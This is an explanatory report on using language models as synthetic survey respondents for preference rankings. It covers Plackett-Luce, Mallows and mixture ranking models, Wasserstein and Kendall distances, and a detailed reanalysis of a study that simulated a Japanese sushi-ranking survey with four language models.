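# Language models as synthetic survey respondents for preference rankings

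## Rankings, populations and the models that describe them

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey question as a person would. Researchers use such answers to try out a questionnaire before they pay for interviews, or to replace the interviews. Many of the questions ask the respondent to rank items such as foods, public projects, policies or chatbot replies by preference.

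The simplest way to collect synthetic rankings is repeated sampling, in which the researcher asks the same question many times and treats the answers as a sample of people. The answers vary because language models generate text partly at random. In persona conditioning, the researcher describes a person in the prompt (age, region, stated tastes) and asks for that person's answer. Few-shot examples are a handful of real human answers included in the prompt as guidance. With verbalised scores, the language model writes a number for each item, and a formula turns the numbers into rankings. In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried all four methods on a Japanese survey about sushi.

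### What a ranking survey records

A ranking survey asks each respondent to put a list of items in order. Some surveys ask for the complete order, others only for the top few items or for a choice between two. Analysts often simplify the results. But counting only first choices discards the information in the other ranks, as *Modeling heterogeneity in ranked responses by nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2011) points out, and averaging the rank positions treats them as measurements on a continuous scale, which they may not be.

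Three items have six possible orders, four items have 24, and ten items have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800. People's rankings vary widely. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes a Netflix data set with 1,256 rankings of four items in which all 24 orders occur, and a set of 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi with 4,926 distinct orders. A population's preferences are therefore a distribution over orderings, which gives the share of people who hold each possible order. A single list ("the public prefers apples to bananas to cherries") summarizes that distribution, and very different populations can have the same summary.

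### Three kinds of match

Suppose four people rank an apple (A), a banana (B) and a cherry (C) from first to last. Ann and Ben both answer ACB, and Cara and Dan both answer BAC. The apple's average position is 1.5, the banana's is 2 and the cherry's is 2.5, so ordering the fruits by average position gives ABC, a ranking that none of the four people gave.

A synthetic sample can resemble these people in three respects. It matches the average order if it places the items in the same overall sequence. It matches the spread if the same orderings turn up in the same proportions. It matches individuals if the answer generated for Ann is Ann's answer. Two invented samples show how far these can come apart:

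| Person | Real ranking | Copied sample | Swapped sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | ACB | ABC | BAC |
| Ben | ACB | ABC | BAC |
| Cara | BAC | ABC | ACB |
| Dan | BAC | ABC | ACB |

The copied sample matches the real population only in its average order. Its respondents all agree, while the real population is evenly split. This report calls this fault concentration, meaning that synthetic answers are more alike than real people's answers. The swapped sample has the right average order and the right spread, but it assigns every answer to the wrong person. A sample that matched every person's answer would also have the right average order and spread, but a sample can have both without matching individuals.

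The kind of match needed depends on how the rankings will be used. A city that will fund just the most popular project may need only the average ranking. A shop choosing three products to please most of its customers needs to know how preferences vary, because a second product adds little if it appeals to the same customers as the first. Recommending a product to one person requires that person's own ranking.

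### Measuring the distance between rankings

Kendall distance is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The rankings ACB and BAC both put the apple above the cherry, but they order apple and banana differently, and also banana and cherry, so the distance is 2/3. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, reversed rankings have a distance of 1, and unrelated rankings have an average distance of 1/2. Ten items make 45 pairs, so a distance of 0.2 means that nine pairs are reversed. Some papers, including *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026), define Kendall distance as the number of reversed pairs (2 for ACB and BAC) and call the share a normalised distance.

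Kendall's tau expresses the Kendall distance on a correlation scale. It is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total number of pairs. For ACB and BAC, tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. For rankings without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the normalized Kendall distance.

Kendall distance, computed person by person, measures how closely each synthetic answer matches the individual it stands for. Each answer in the copied sample lies 1/3 from its person, and each answer in the swapped sample lies 2/3 away. The copied sample is therefore more accurate for individuals, though it holds no information about any of them, since ABC is as far from Cara as from Ann. Baek and colleagues therefore compare the average distance from a synthetic ranking to its own person with the average distance to a person picked at random. Only a clear gap between the two shows that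 the persona in the prompt gave the language model information about that person's tastes, and in the sushi survey they found practically no gap.

The usual measure for the spread is the Wasserstein distance, the least average change needed to turn one collection of rankings into another. For two collections of equal size, it is the smallest average Kendall distance that can be achieved by pairing each synthetic ranking with a different real one. Who gave which answer does not matter, so the swapped sample scores 0. In the copied sample, every ABC differs by one pair in three from any real ranking it could be matched with, so the distance is 1/3.

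A third sample is pure noise, with each of the six possible orders occurring equally often. To match the population, half of its rankings must become ACB and half BAC. The plan with the fewest reversals changes ACB, CAB and ABC to ACB, reversing 0, 1 and 1 pairs, and changes BAC, BCA and CBA to BAC, reversing 0, 1 and 2. That makes 5 reversals out of a possible 18, a distance of about 0.28. The random sample is therefore closer to the population than the copied sample, even though the copied sample has the average order exactly right. The same thing happens with real surveys as in this small example, so a Wasserstein distance is hard to interpret without the distance for random rankings beside it.

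### Three ranking models

A few hundred respondents are too few to reliably estimate the share of people who hold each of 3.6 million possible orderings. A ranking model avoids this problem by using a formula that calculates the probability of every ordering from a small set of numbers.

The Plackett-Luce model gives each item a positive weight and treats a ranking as a series of choices: the top item from the whole list, then the next from what is left, and so on, each with probability proportional to its weight among the items remaining. *PLMIX* (2016) compares this to drawing from an urn without putting anything back. If w₁ is the weight of the item ranked first, w₂ that of the item ranked second, and so on down to wₙ, then

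P(ranking) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ₋₁/(wₙ₋₁ + wₙ).

If the apple has weight 3, the banana 2 and the cherry 1, the apple comes first with probability 3/6, and the banana then beats the cherry with probability 2/3. The ranking ABC therefore has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, while CBA has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. Only the proportions matter, so weights of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same results. The formula assumes that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer, an assumption that Turner and colleagues trace to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. In this example, the odds of choosing the apple over the banana are 3 to 2 whether or not the cherry is available.

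With only two items, Plackett-Luce becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which item i beats item j with probability

P(i over j) = wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ).

With the same weights, the apple beats the banana with probability 3/5 and the cherry with probability 3/4, and the banana beats the cherry with probability 2/3. According to Newman (2022), *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952. The model can also be written with each weight as e raised to a score s, so that the probability depends only on the difference between two scores. AI developers use this form to train reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which people choose between pairs of replies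 and training adjusts the scores until their differences predict the choices.

The Mallows model has no weights. It starts from one central order and makes any other ordering less likely the more pairs it reverses:

P(ranking) = φᵈ/Z,

where d is the number of pairs reversed relative to the central order, φ (phi) is a number between 0 and 1, and Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. At φ = 0 everybody holds the central order, and at φ = 1 all orderings are equally likely. Take ABC as the centre and φ = 0.5. The six orderings then have relative sizes 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, which sum to Z = 2.625, and ABC has probability 1/2.625, or 0.381. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, write the same thing as e to the power −αd/n, with n the number of items. Their α runs the other way: a large α, like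 a small φ, means close agreement.

| Ordering | Pairs reversed from ABC | Plackett-Luce, weights 3, 2, 1 | Mallows, centre ABC, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 0.333 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 1 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| BAC | 1 | 0.250 | 0.190 |
| BCA | 2 | 0.083 | 0.095 |
| CAB | 2 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 3 | 0.067 | 0.048 |

The two models give distributions with the same general shape but differ in detail. Mallows gives ACB and BAC the same probability, since each reverses one pair. Plackett-Luce makes BAC more likely, because the banana has a larger weight than the cherry and so a better chance of being ranked first.

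### Fitting a model to answers

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to estimate the weights in such a formula. The estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed answers most probable.

Zermelo's method can still be used to fit the Bradley-Terry model. It starts with any positive weights. For each comparison an item took part in, it computes 1 divided by the sum of the two items' weights, then adds up the results. It replaces the item's weight with its number of wins divided by that total, does the same for the other items, and repeats until the weights stop changing. At that point, each item's predicted number of wins equals the number it actually won. Newman proved that a slightly rearranged version reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster. Similar iterations fit the Plackett-Luce model to longer rankings.

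The weights have finite estimates only if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If every respondent puts the apple first, a larger apple weight always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. Among hundreds of real people, someone usually disagrees. Concentrated synthetic answers are more likely to fail this condition, and the copied sample above, with four identical rankings, has no finite estimate. Turner and colleagues add a few imaginary comparisons with a hypothetical item, which keeps the weights finite and pulls them slightly towards equality.

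Fitting a Mallows model means finding the central order with the fewest reversals summed over all respondents, and then the φ that best fits the remaining disagreement. With three items, researchers can try all six possible orders. With many items, the search becomes intractable (it is NP-hard, as Vitelli and colleagues note), so they use approximations. Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan fall into two camps, but the model allows only one central order. The search for it ends in a tie because ABC, ACB and BAC each give a total of four reversals.

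### Mixtures

Plackett-Luce fits the two camps no better. The best-fitting weights for the four fruit rankings are about 0.61 for the apple, 0.22 for the banana and 0.17 for the cherry. With these weights, the most probable ordering is ABC, which nobody gave. It has a probability of 34%, and the two observed orderings have a combined probability of 44%.

A mixture model allows for several groups, each with its own ranking model and its own share of the population. The probability of an ordering is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares. Group membership does not have to be known beforehand. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits mixtures of Plackett-Luce models by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current models to compute the probability that each ranking came from each group. The second refits each group's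 model, weighting every ranking by those probabilities, and updates the shares. Vitelli and colleagues fit mixtures of Mallows models, in which each group has its own central order. A mixture can also describe the answers of a single language model if its choices switch between several orderings.

Short rankings limit what a mixture model can recover. Suppose one population is split evenly between the rankings ABCD and BADC, and another between ABDC and BACD. Li and colleagues show that if each respondent ranks only three of the four items, both populations produce exactly the same data. More generally, a mixture of k Plackett-Luce models is not uniquely determined by rankings of 2k − 1 items or fewer, so even two groups require rankings of at least four items. Pairwise choices are even less informative. In a simulation with three or four groups, a mixture fitted to pairwise choices sorted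 the answers into groups no better than random guessing. A survey that records only such choices can yield a good average order without revealing the groups.

### Where the idea came from

The use of language models as survey respondents goes back to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used answers from real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, to write short first-person backstories covering traits such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then measured the probability GPT-3 gave each candidate's name as the completion of a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They called the method silicon sampling. Because the backstories came from a representative survey, the mix of simulated people was also representative, even though GPT-3's internet training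 text does not represent any particular population.

GPT-3's overall vote shares were close to those of the human respondents. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, against 40.4% among the respondents, and Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, against 47.7%. In 2020 it overestimated Trump's share by six points. Argyle and colleagues also compared each simulated vote with the vote of the person whose backstory was used. The two agreed in 85 to 89% of cases, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. This is a kind of individual match, but an easy one, because the backstory already stated the person's party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but for independents in 2020 it was 53%, close to chance, with a correlation of 0.02. In a further study with a wider range of questions, they compared how strongly the answers were associated with one another and explicitly did not assess individual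 agreement.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 opinion-poll questions to nine language models and compared the probabilities of their answers with the distribution of answers from the US public and from 60 groups within it. The comparison used a Wasserstein distance on ordered answers, so if everybody says "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all". Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. Describing a group in the prompt modestly improved the match for most models, but they still matched some groups better than others. The newest model tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, had been tuned with human feedback to be more helpful. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even on subjects such as gun rights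 where members of the same party disagree.

In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues returned to the election survey, asking ChatGPT to rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings put the groups in largely the right order, so the simplest of the three matches held. But the synthetic ratings varied much less than the human ones, and the links between personal traits and ratings were often wrong. Tigre and Souto (2026) cite this result among other documented failures in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*. Of the estimated relationships, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. Tigre and Souto distinguish two causes of error that a good overall average can hide. A synthetic panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or the answers it gives for each kind of person may be wrong. Reweighting can correct the mix if the panel includes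 enough people of each kind, but correcting the answers requires data from real people.

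## Ten kinds of sushi: four prompts and a ranking model

Baek and colleagues tried to reproduce human rankings from a survey by Toshihiro Kamishima, who used it in a 2003 paper on recommending products based on people's rankings. Each of 5,000 people in Japan ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, without ties: shrimp, sea eel, tuna, squid, sea urchin, salmon roe, egg, fatty tuna, tuna roll and cucumber roll. Kamishima also recorded each person's sex, age and region. *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014), an entry in PrefLib, an online library of preference data, lists two companion files in which the respondents ranked and scored items from a list of 100 kinds.

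Baek and colleagues used the first 600 of the ten-item rankings as their target population. They wanted to know whether a seller with no survey data could use synthetic rankings to decide which sushi to offer.

Statisticians have tested ranking methods on this survey for two decades, so there is plenty of work to compare with. Its fame is also a drawback, because published papers report which sushi ranked first and language models may have been trained on those papers. If a synthetic sample ranks fatty tuna first, that could come from general knowledge of Japanese food or from a summary of the survey the sample is meant to replace.

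### Four prompts

All four prompts begin with the same background, which introduces the subject as sushi preferences among Japanese consumers and describes each of the ten items: whether it is a roll, whether it is seafood, which of 12 ingredient groups it belongs to, how heavy it tastes, how often people eat it, how widely shops sell it, and a price score from 0 to 6. Some of these facts are strong hints about which items people prefer. People tend to eat what they like, so a language model could produce a passable average order from the eating frequencies alone. Each prompt then asks for an explanation of the reasoning before the final answer.

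**One ranking per call.** In this simplest form of repeated sampling, every call uses the same prompt to request the ranking "a Japanese respondent" would give, written as the numbers 0 to 9 from most to least preferred. If the written reasoning contains the same view of Japanese taste each time, the rankings will hardly vary.

**One ranking per call, with a persona.** This prompt uses persona conditioning, telling the language model to "pretend you are" the person described. The description gives the person's sex, one of six age bands from 15–19 to 60 and over, and the prefecture, region and half of Japan (eastern or western) where they live now. It gives the same geographic details for where they grew up, when Kamishima's data include them. The personas come from real respondents outside the target 600. They contain nothing about food, so a persona can help only to the extent that taste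 in sushi varies with age, sex and geography, and that the model has learned how it varies.

The batch generation prompt requests a "representative batch" of 30 rankings in one answer, but also describes the rankings as independent. These requests conflict because a language model writes in sequence, so earlier rankings can influence later ones. The model can add a kind of eater missing from the earlier rankings, which a series of separate calls cannot do, but it can also repeat a pattern with small changes.

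**Scores for the ten items.** The last prompt asks the model to state a score between 0 and 5 for each item. It calls these scores utilities, the economists' word for how much somebody values a thing. The single list of ten scores represents the whole population, and a formula generates individual respondents from it.

### Six real rankings as examples

Each prompt also has a few-shot variant with six real rankings, each introduced as a decision a person made. Baek and colleagues ran the resulting eight methods on four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Mistral Large 3.

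They drew five sets of six examples, 30 real rankings in all, and used each set for many calls. For every method they built 20 synthetic samples, so that they could report an average and its uncertainty. The number of calls to the language model varies widely:

| Prompt | Calls without examples | Calls with examples | Rankings in each synthetic sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 600 | 1,500 | 200 |
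| One ranking, with persona | 600 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Thirty rankings | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Scores | 20 | 20 | 200 |

For the two single-ranking prompts, the researchers collected a pool of 600 answers and drew 20 random samples of 200 from it. When the prompt included examples, they collected a pool of 300 answers for each of the five sets of examples and drew four samples of 200 from each pool. Two samples from the same pool of 600 share about 67 rankings on average, and two from the same pool of 300 share about 133. Because of this overlap, the 20 samples resemble one another more than 20 fresh ones would, so error bars computed from them are somewhat too narrow.

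In batch generation, each call produces 30 rankings. The researchers draw a sample of 50 from these 30, so some rankings must occur more than once.

### From ten scores to 200 rankings

Sorting a list of scores gives a single ranking. To get a varied sample, Baek and colleagues turn the scores into the weights of a Plackett-Luce model and draw 200 rankings from it.

An equivalent procedure starts with a score for each item. For every imaginary respondent, it adds a random amount to each of the ten scores, then ranks the items by their new scores. If the random amounts are independent and all come from one particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues, 2018) calls any model of this type a random utility model and uses this description to compare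 ranking models.

The language model supplies the ten typical scores, and the formula supplies all the disagreement between people. Whether the 200 rankings are as varied as those of real respondents depends on how large the scores are compared with the random amounts.

### Why the scale of the scores matters

In the prompt, Baek and colleagues describe the scores as "scale/shift invariant", meaning that it makes no difference if the language model multiplies them all by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. That is true of the order one gets by sorting. It cannot be true of the 200 rankings, because Plackett-Luce weights must be positive, and there are two common ways to turn scores into weights. One raises the number e to the power of each score. The other uses the scores themselves as the weights. With three items, the chances of first place, in percent, come out as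 follows:

| Scores | Exponentiated scores | Scores used directly |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2 | 71, 26, 4 | 45, 36, 18 |
| 4, 3, 1 (each lowered by 1) | 71, 26, 4 | 50, 38, 13 |
| 2.5, 2, 1 (each halved) | 55, 33, 12 | 45, 36, 18 |

If the model exponentiates the scores, adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the result, but multiplying them all by a constant can. If it uses the scores directly, only multiplying is safe.

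The researchers write, "we use a Plackett–Luce model to sample 200 rankings", which fits either version. Two details of the prompt suggest that they exponentiated the utilities. Under the prompt, utilities can be any real numbers, but a negative number cannot serve as a weight. The prompt also allows a score of 0, which as a direct weight would put an item behind every item with a positive score in all 200 rankings.

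If the scores are exponentiated, an item that scores one point higher than another wins 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, of the comparisons between them. The prompt does not include this rule, and the right differences would be hard for the language model to infer. In a model that Mao and colleagues fitted to the human data, fatty tuna ranks above tuna with probability 0.692, and tuna above shrimp with probability 0.554. To match these probabilities, the scores would have to differ by about 0.8 between fatty tuna and tuna, and by about 0.2 between tuna and shrimp. A language model that rates the three 5, 4 and 3 gets their order right but overstates how much people agree on it.

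The effect is large with ten items. If the scores run from 5 down to 0 in equal steps, the top item comes first in 43% of the synthetic rankings. If the language model instead spaces the same items evenly between 5 and 3, the top item comes first in 22%. The average order is the same in both samples, and the difference in spread comes entirely from how much of the 0-to-5 scale the language model used.

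Fitting a Plackett-Luce model to real rankings avoids this problem because the data determine the scale of the scores. The more the respondents disagree, the closer together the best-fitting scores are. A researcher with even a modest number of real rankings could use them to set the scale of the verbalised scores, by estimating a single number and multiplying all the language model's scores by it. The six examples in the few-shot prompt provide some evidence of how much people disagree, but the language model has to turn that evidence into scores without being given the formula that will use them.

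### What one set of scores leaves out

Even with a perfect scale, a single Plackett-Luce model makes two assumptions that the sushi data contradict. It assumes that the random amounts have the same typical size for every item, so no item can be more controversial than another with the same score. It also assumes that these amounts are independent, so someone who likes one item more than most people do is no more or less likely to like another.

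Suppose one item is controversial, so that half the population ranks it first and the other half ranks it last, while people are indifferent among the other nine. To come first half the time, the item needs a weight equal to the other nine combined. With that weight, the model ranks it last only about once in 49,000 rankings. A smaller weight makes last place more common but first place rarer.

Sea urchin comes close to this pattern. Vitelli and colleagues fitted mixtures of Mallows models with one to ten groups to all 5,000 rankings. They chose six groups because adding more brought the rankings only slightly closer to their groups' central orders. The table gives each group's share of the population and its central order.

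| Share | Agreement (α) | Central order, from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 3.62 | fatty tuna, sea urchin, salmon roe, sea eel, tuna, shrimp, squid, tuna roll, egg, cucumber roll |
| 13% | 2.55 | shrimp, sea eel, egg, squid, cucumber roll, tuna, tuna roll, fatty tuna, salmon roe, sea urchin |
| 11% | 3.80 | sea urchin, fatty tuna, shrimp, tuna, squid, tuna roll, salmon roe, cucumber roll, egg, sea eel |
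| 12% | 4.02 | fatty tuna, salmon roe, tuna, tuna roll, shrimp, egg, squid, cucumber roll, sea eel, sea urchin |
| 12% | 4.46 | fatty tuna, tuna, tuna roll, shrimp, squid, sea eel, egg, cucumber roll, salmon roe, sea urchin |
| 28% | 1.86 | fatty tuna, tuna, sea eel, shrimp, salmon roe, tuna roll, squid, sea urchin, egg, cucumber roll |

Vitelli and colleagues measured distance here with the footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved, instead of counting reversed pairs. Swapping two neighbouring items moves each of them one place, which adds 2 to the distance. In the group with the closest agreement (α = 4.46), a ranking one such swap away from the central order is 59% less likely than the central order itself. In the largest group it is only 31% less likely, so the people described in the last line of the table share that order only loosely.

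The groups are reasonably stable, and most respondents belong to one of them with high probability. Vitelli and colleagues also compared the six groups with an earlier mixture by Lu and Boutilier and found a plausible counterpart for each, though two groups shared one.

Groups with 35% of the population put sea urchin first or second, and groups with 37% put it last. Every group puts squid between fourth and seventh. Yet their average positions, weighted by group size, are close, at 6.5 for sea urchin and 6.1 for squid. No choice of weights in a Plackett-Luce model can reproduce both patterns, because whichever of the two has the larger weight must do better against every other item. If everybody holds exactly the central order of their group, which overstates the agreement within groups but keeps the arithmetic simple, sea urchin beats tuna in 35% of rankings and squid does so in only 13%.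 But squid beats cucumber roll in every ranking, while sea urchin does so in only 63%.

The assumption of independence fails as well. The top three items in the 24% group are fatty tuna, sea urchin and salmon roe, and the same three come last in the group that puts shrimp first. Egg and cucumber roll are at most two places apart in every group. In a Plackett-Luce population, knowing that somebody prefers sea urchin to tuna gives no information about whether they prefer salmon roe to shrimp. In the simplified sushi population, 35% of people hold the first preference, 36% hold the second, and 24% hold both. If the two were unrelated, only about 13% would hold both. A seller who assumed independence would overestimate how many extra customers salmon roe brings in when sea urchin is already on the menu.

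Vitelli and colleagues expected to find these groups because food culture differs between Japanese regions, and the persona prompt depends on the same idea. But the groups come from the rankings alone, not the respondents' addresses, so they may cut across regions. Six examples are also few for a population this varied. If they were drawn at random, there is about an even chance that none comes from the group that puts sea urchin first.

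### Models with room for disagreement

A mixture is one remedy. Mao and colleagues tried a smaller change, which keeps a single population but lets some items divide people more than others. In their model the random amounts follow normal distributions, and each item has its own standard deviation σ as well as its own mean score μ. The probability that item j ranks above item k is

P(j over k) = Φ((μⱼ − μₖ)/√(σⱼ² + σₖ²)),

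where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the better item wins 76% of the time. Raise one standard deviation to 3 and the figure falls to 62%. A controversial item therefore wins more often against stronger items and loses more often against weaker ones, as sea urchin does.

This model has two parameters per item, 20 in all, and matched the human pairwise shares much more closely than either Plackett-Luce or a single Mallows model. Overfitting is not a serious worry with so few parameters and 5,000 rankings. Sea urchin had the largest standard deviation and tuna roll the smallest. Fatty tuna at the top and cucumber roll at the bottom were clearly separated from the rest, while preferences between many neighbouring items in the middle were almost evenly split. Mao and colleagues attribute the Mallows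 model's poor fit to its assumption that the chance of a correct order depends only on how many places apart two items are. It therefore cannot combine clear preferences at the ends of the list with near-indifference in the middle.

A normal distribution has one peak, so the normal model can represent widely varying opinions of sea urchin, with most people somewhere in between, but not separate groups who like it and dislike it. The random amounts are also still independent, so the model leaves out the link between sea urchin and salmon roe.

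Shi (2026), in *Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data*, proposes a method that can represent such links without placing each person in a single group. It assumes a small number of taste types, each with its own list of scores. Each person's scores are a weighted average of the types' scores, with weights specific to that person. The Plackett-Luce model then uses the exponentials of the person's scores to calculate the probability of each ranking.

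Suppose, as an invented example, that one type scores sea urchin 2 points above egg and another scores it 3 points below. For a person who is 70% the first type and 30% the second, the difference is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so sea urchin has a 62% probability of ranking above egg. If the weights are swapped, the difference is −1.5 and the probability is 18%. The same weights apply to all the items, so if the first type also likes salmon roe, people weighted towards that type will tend to like both.

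Shi's method generates synthetic rankings without a language model. It estimates the types and everyone's weights from real rankings, learns how the weights vary across the population, draws weights for new, imaginary people, and produces a ranking for each of them. To identify the types, it assumes that at least one respondent belongs wholly to each. Because adding the same number to all of a type's scores changes nothing, as described above, the method fixes the shift by making each type's scores sum to zero. The scale needs no such rule because the real rankings determine it.

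A seller without survey data cannot use this method but could apply the same idea with prompts. The seller could ask a language model for a list of scores for each kind of eater and the share of people of each kind, then sample from the resulting mixture. With their score prompt, Baek and colleagues ask for a single list. They collect 20 such lists but draw a separate sample of 200 rankings from each and never pool them, so every sample has the limits of a single Plackett-Luce model. Samples of rankings that the language model writes directly do not have those limits. They can contain one group that loves sea urchin and another that hates it, provided that the language model writes rankings of both kinds.

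## Ten kinds of sushi: how close the synthetic rankings came

Baek and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the synthetic rankings and the 600 real ones; a lower distance means a closer match. Each cell in the table gives the average distance without examples, then the distance with six real rankings in the prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Mistral Large 3 |
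|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.24 |
| One ranking, with persona | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| One ranking | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.27 |
| Thirty rankings | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.35 |

The researchers also measured small samples of real respondents and got 0.29 for five people, 0.24 for 15 and 0.19 for 30. By this measure, ten scores and a formula did about as well as interviewing 30 people.

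A set of 200 random orderings, which contain no information about sushi, scored 0.23. That was closer to the population than 19 of the 32 combinations of prompt and language model, and level with three more. The other ten combinations beat random orderings, including seven of the eight that used scores, and so did the sample of 30 real people. Baek and colleagues say that random orderings had the smallest distance of all, but this is true only of the methods in their main figure, which shows two GPT-4o prompts (one ranking, with and without a persona) and the samples of five and 15 real people. Even there, the prompt without a persona ties with random orderings at two decimals.

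### Why random orderings score well

Suppose 60% of a population ranks three items ABC and the other 40% ranks them CBA. A sample in which all six orderings are equally common is at a distance of 0.26 from this population. A sample in which everybody answers ABC is at a distance of 0.40, because 40% of its rankings would have to be completely reversed to match. The first sample is closer because it includes rankings similar to those of both groups, even though only the second shows the majority's favourite.

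A varied sample offers more good pairings between synthetic and real rankings. In the sushi data, a random ordering differs from a randomly chosen respondent's ranking by 0.497 on average, and a persona's ranking differs by 0.369, so the persona rankings clearly match people's tastes better. After the best pairing, however, the average distance is 0.23 for the random orderings and 0.22 to 0.24 for the personas. Pairing removes more than half of the distance for random orderings but only 35 to 40% for the personas, and it would remove none if all the synthetic rankings were identical. The persona rankings start closer to popular taste but are less varied, and these two effects roughly cancel out.

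Mao and colleagues found near-even splits among the middle items. This also helps the random orderings, since a coin toss describes such preferences well.

Random orderings are also a useful baseline for the score prompt, since a Plackett-Luce model with ten equal scores produces random orderings. Both samples contain 200 rankings, so the improvement from 0.23 to about 0.19 or 0.20 comes from the differences between the language model's scores. The rest of the closeness comes from the formula's built-in randomness.

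### The effect of sample size

Even a sample of real people lies some distance from its population if the sample is small. In the fruit example at the start of this report, a researcher who interviews only Ann gets a distance of 1/3, which is worse than the 0.28 for pure noise. Interviewing two of the four people at random lowers the average distance to 1/9.

With five sushi respondents, each ranking represents 120 people, but no single ordering is shared by close to that many. The result of comparing 200 random orderings with 15 real ones therefore depends on sample size as well as content. A fair comparison would match 200 synthetic rankings with 200 real ones, but the largest real sample in the table is 30. A larger real sample would score below 0.19, so the synthetic scores are probably worse than those of a real survey of equal size.

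But the comparison also favors the real samples in one way. Baek and colleagues drew them from the same 600 people they were trying to match, so each sample is partly compared with itself. A sample of 30 makes up 5% of the 600, and a sample of 200 would make up a third. Drawing the real samples from the other 4,400 respondents would avoid this overlap.

The right comparison for the prompt that requests 30 rankings at once is a sample of 30 real people. The real sample scored 0.19 and the synthetic batches scored 0.25 to 0.35, so the batches were not representative, even though the prompt specified a representative batch.

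### Matching a persona to its own person

Baek and colleagues tested whether each persona's ranking matched that of the real person it was based on. The average Kendall distance was 0.367 to that person's ranking and 0.369 to a random person's. The difference of 0.002 is about a tenth of one pair out of 45, so the personas' rankings contained practically no information about individual taste.

The fault could lie with the language model or with the personas, which contain only sex, age and geography. Earlier statistical work on the same survey suggests that these traits reveal little about a person's ranking. *Semi-parametric Order-based Generalized Multivariate Regression* (2016) describes methods for predicting each person's ranking from sex, age group, current region and childhood region. The researchers trained them on 2,500 real respondents and tested them on the other 2,500. The best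 method reached an average Kendall's tau of 0.34 (a distance of 0.33), and three others reached 0.31 (about 0.35). Training on thousands of real answers therefore gave predictions only slightly better than the personas'. Much of that accuracy may come from knowing the average order. To measure how much the traits help, the researchers would also need to compare each prediction with a random person's ranking, as Baek and colleagues did.

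*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reports statistically significant differences in the distribution of rankings between men and women, people above and below 30, and eastern and western Japan. According to *Angle-Based Models for Ranking Data* (2017), people in the east like salmon roe and tuna more on average, while people in the west like squid, shrimp and sea eel more.

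A survey of 5,000 people can detect differences that are too small to help predict one person's answer. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022) calculated how central each ranking would be among eastern respondents and among western ones. The two groups overlapped so much that the paper questions whether these ten items reflect the regional difference at all. *A novel sandwich algorithm for empirical Bayes analysis of rank data* (2017) covers four of the ten items: fatty tuna, tuna, sea eel and tuna roll. Their central order was the same for every combination of sex, age and region, with fatty tuna first, but individual rankings within the groups varied substantially. Even with perfect information about these groups, a language model would make many mistakes about individuals.

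More relevant personas did not solve the problem in another experiment by Baek and colleagues. It tested how much consumers in the Philippines would pay for cocoa products, and the personas included how much the person liked chocolate, how often they consumed the product and how much awards influenced them. The average error was 22.44 pesos for the matching person and 23.11 for a random one. This gap was larger than in the sushi survey but still only 3%, so weak personas may not be the whole explanation.

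### Testing the rankings by the decisions they lead to

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic rankings lead to a good menu, since a seller does not need to know which customer likes which sushi. In this test, every customer takes the item on the menu that they rank highest. If that item is in position p of their full ranking, the seller earns 10/p, which is 10 for a first choice, 5 for a second and about 3.3 for a third. Each item has a size, and the total size of the menu must stay within a limit.

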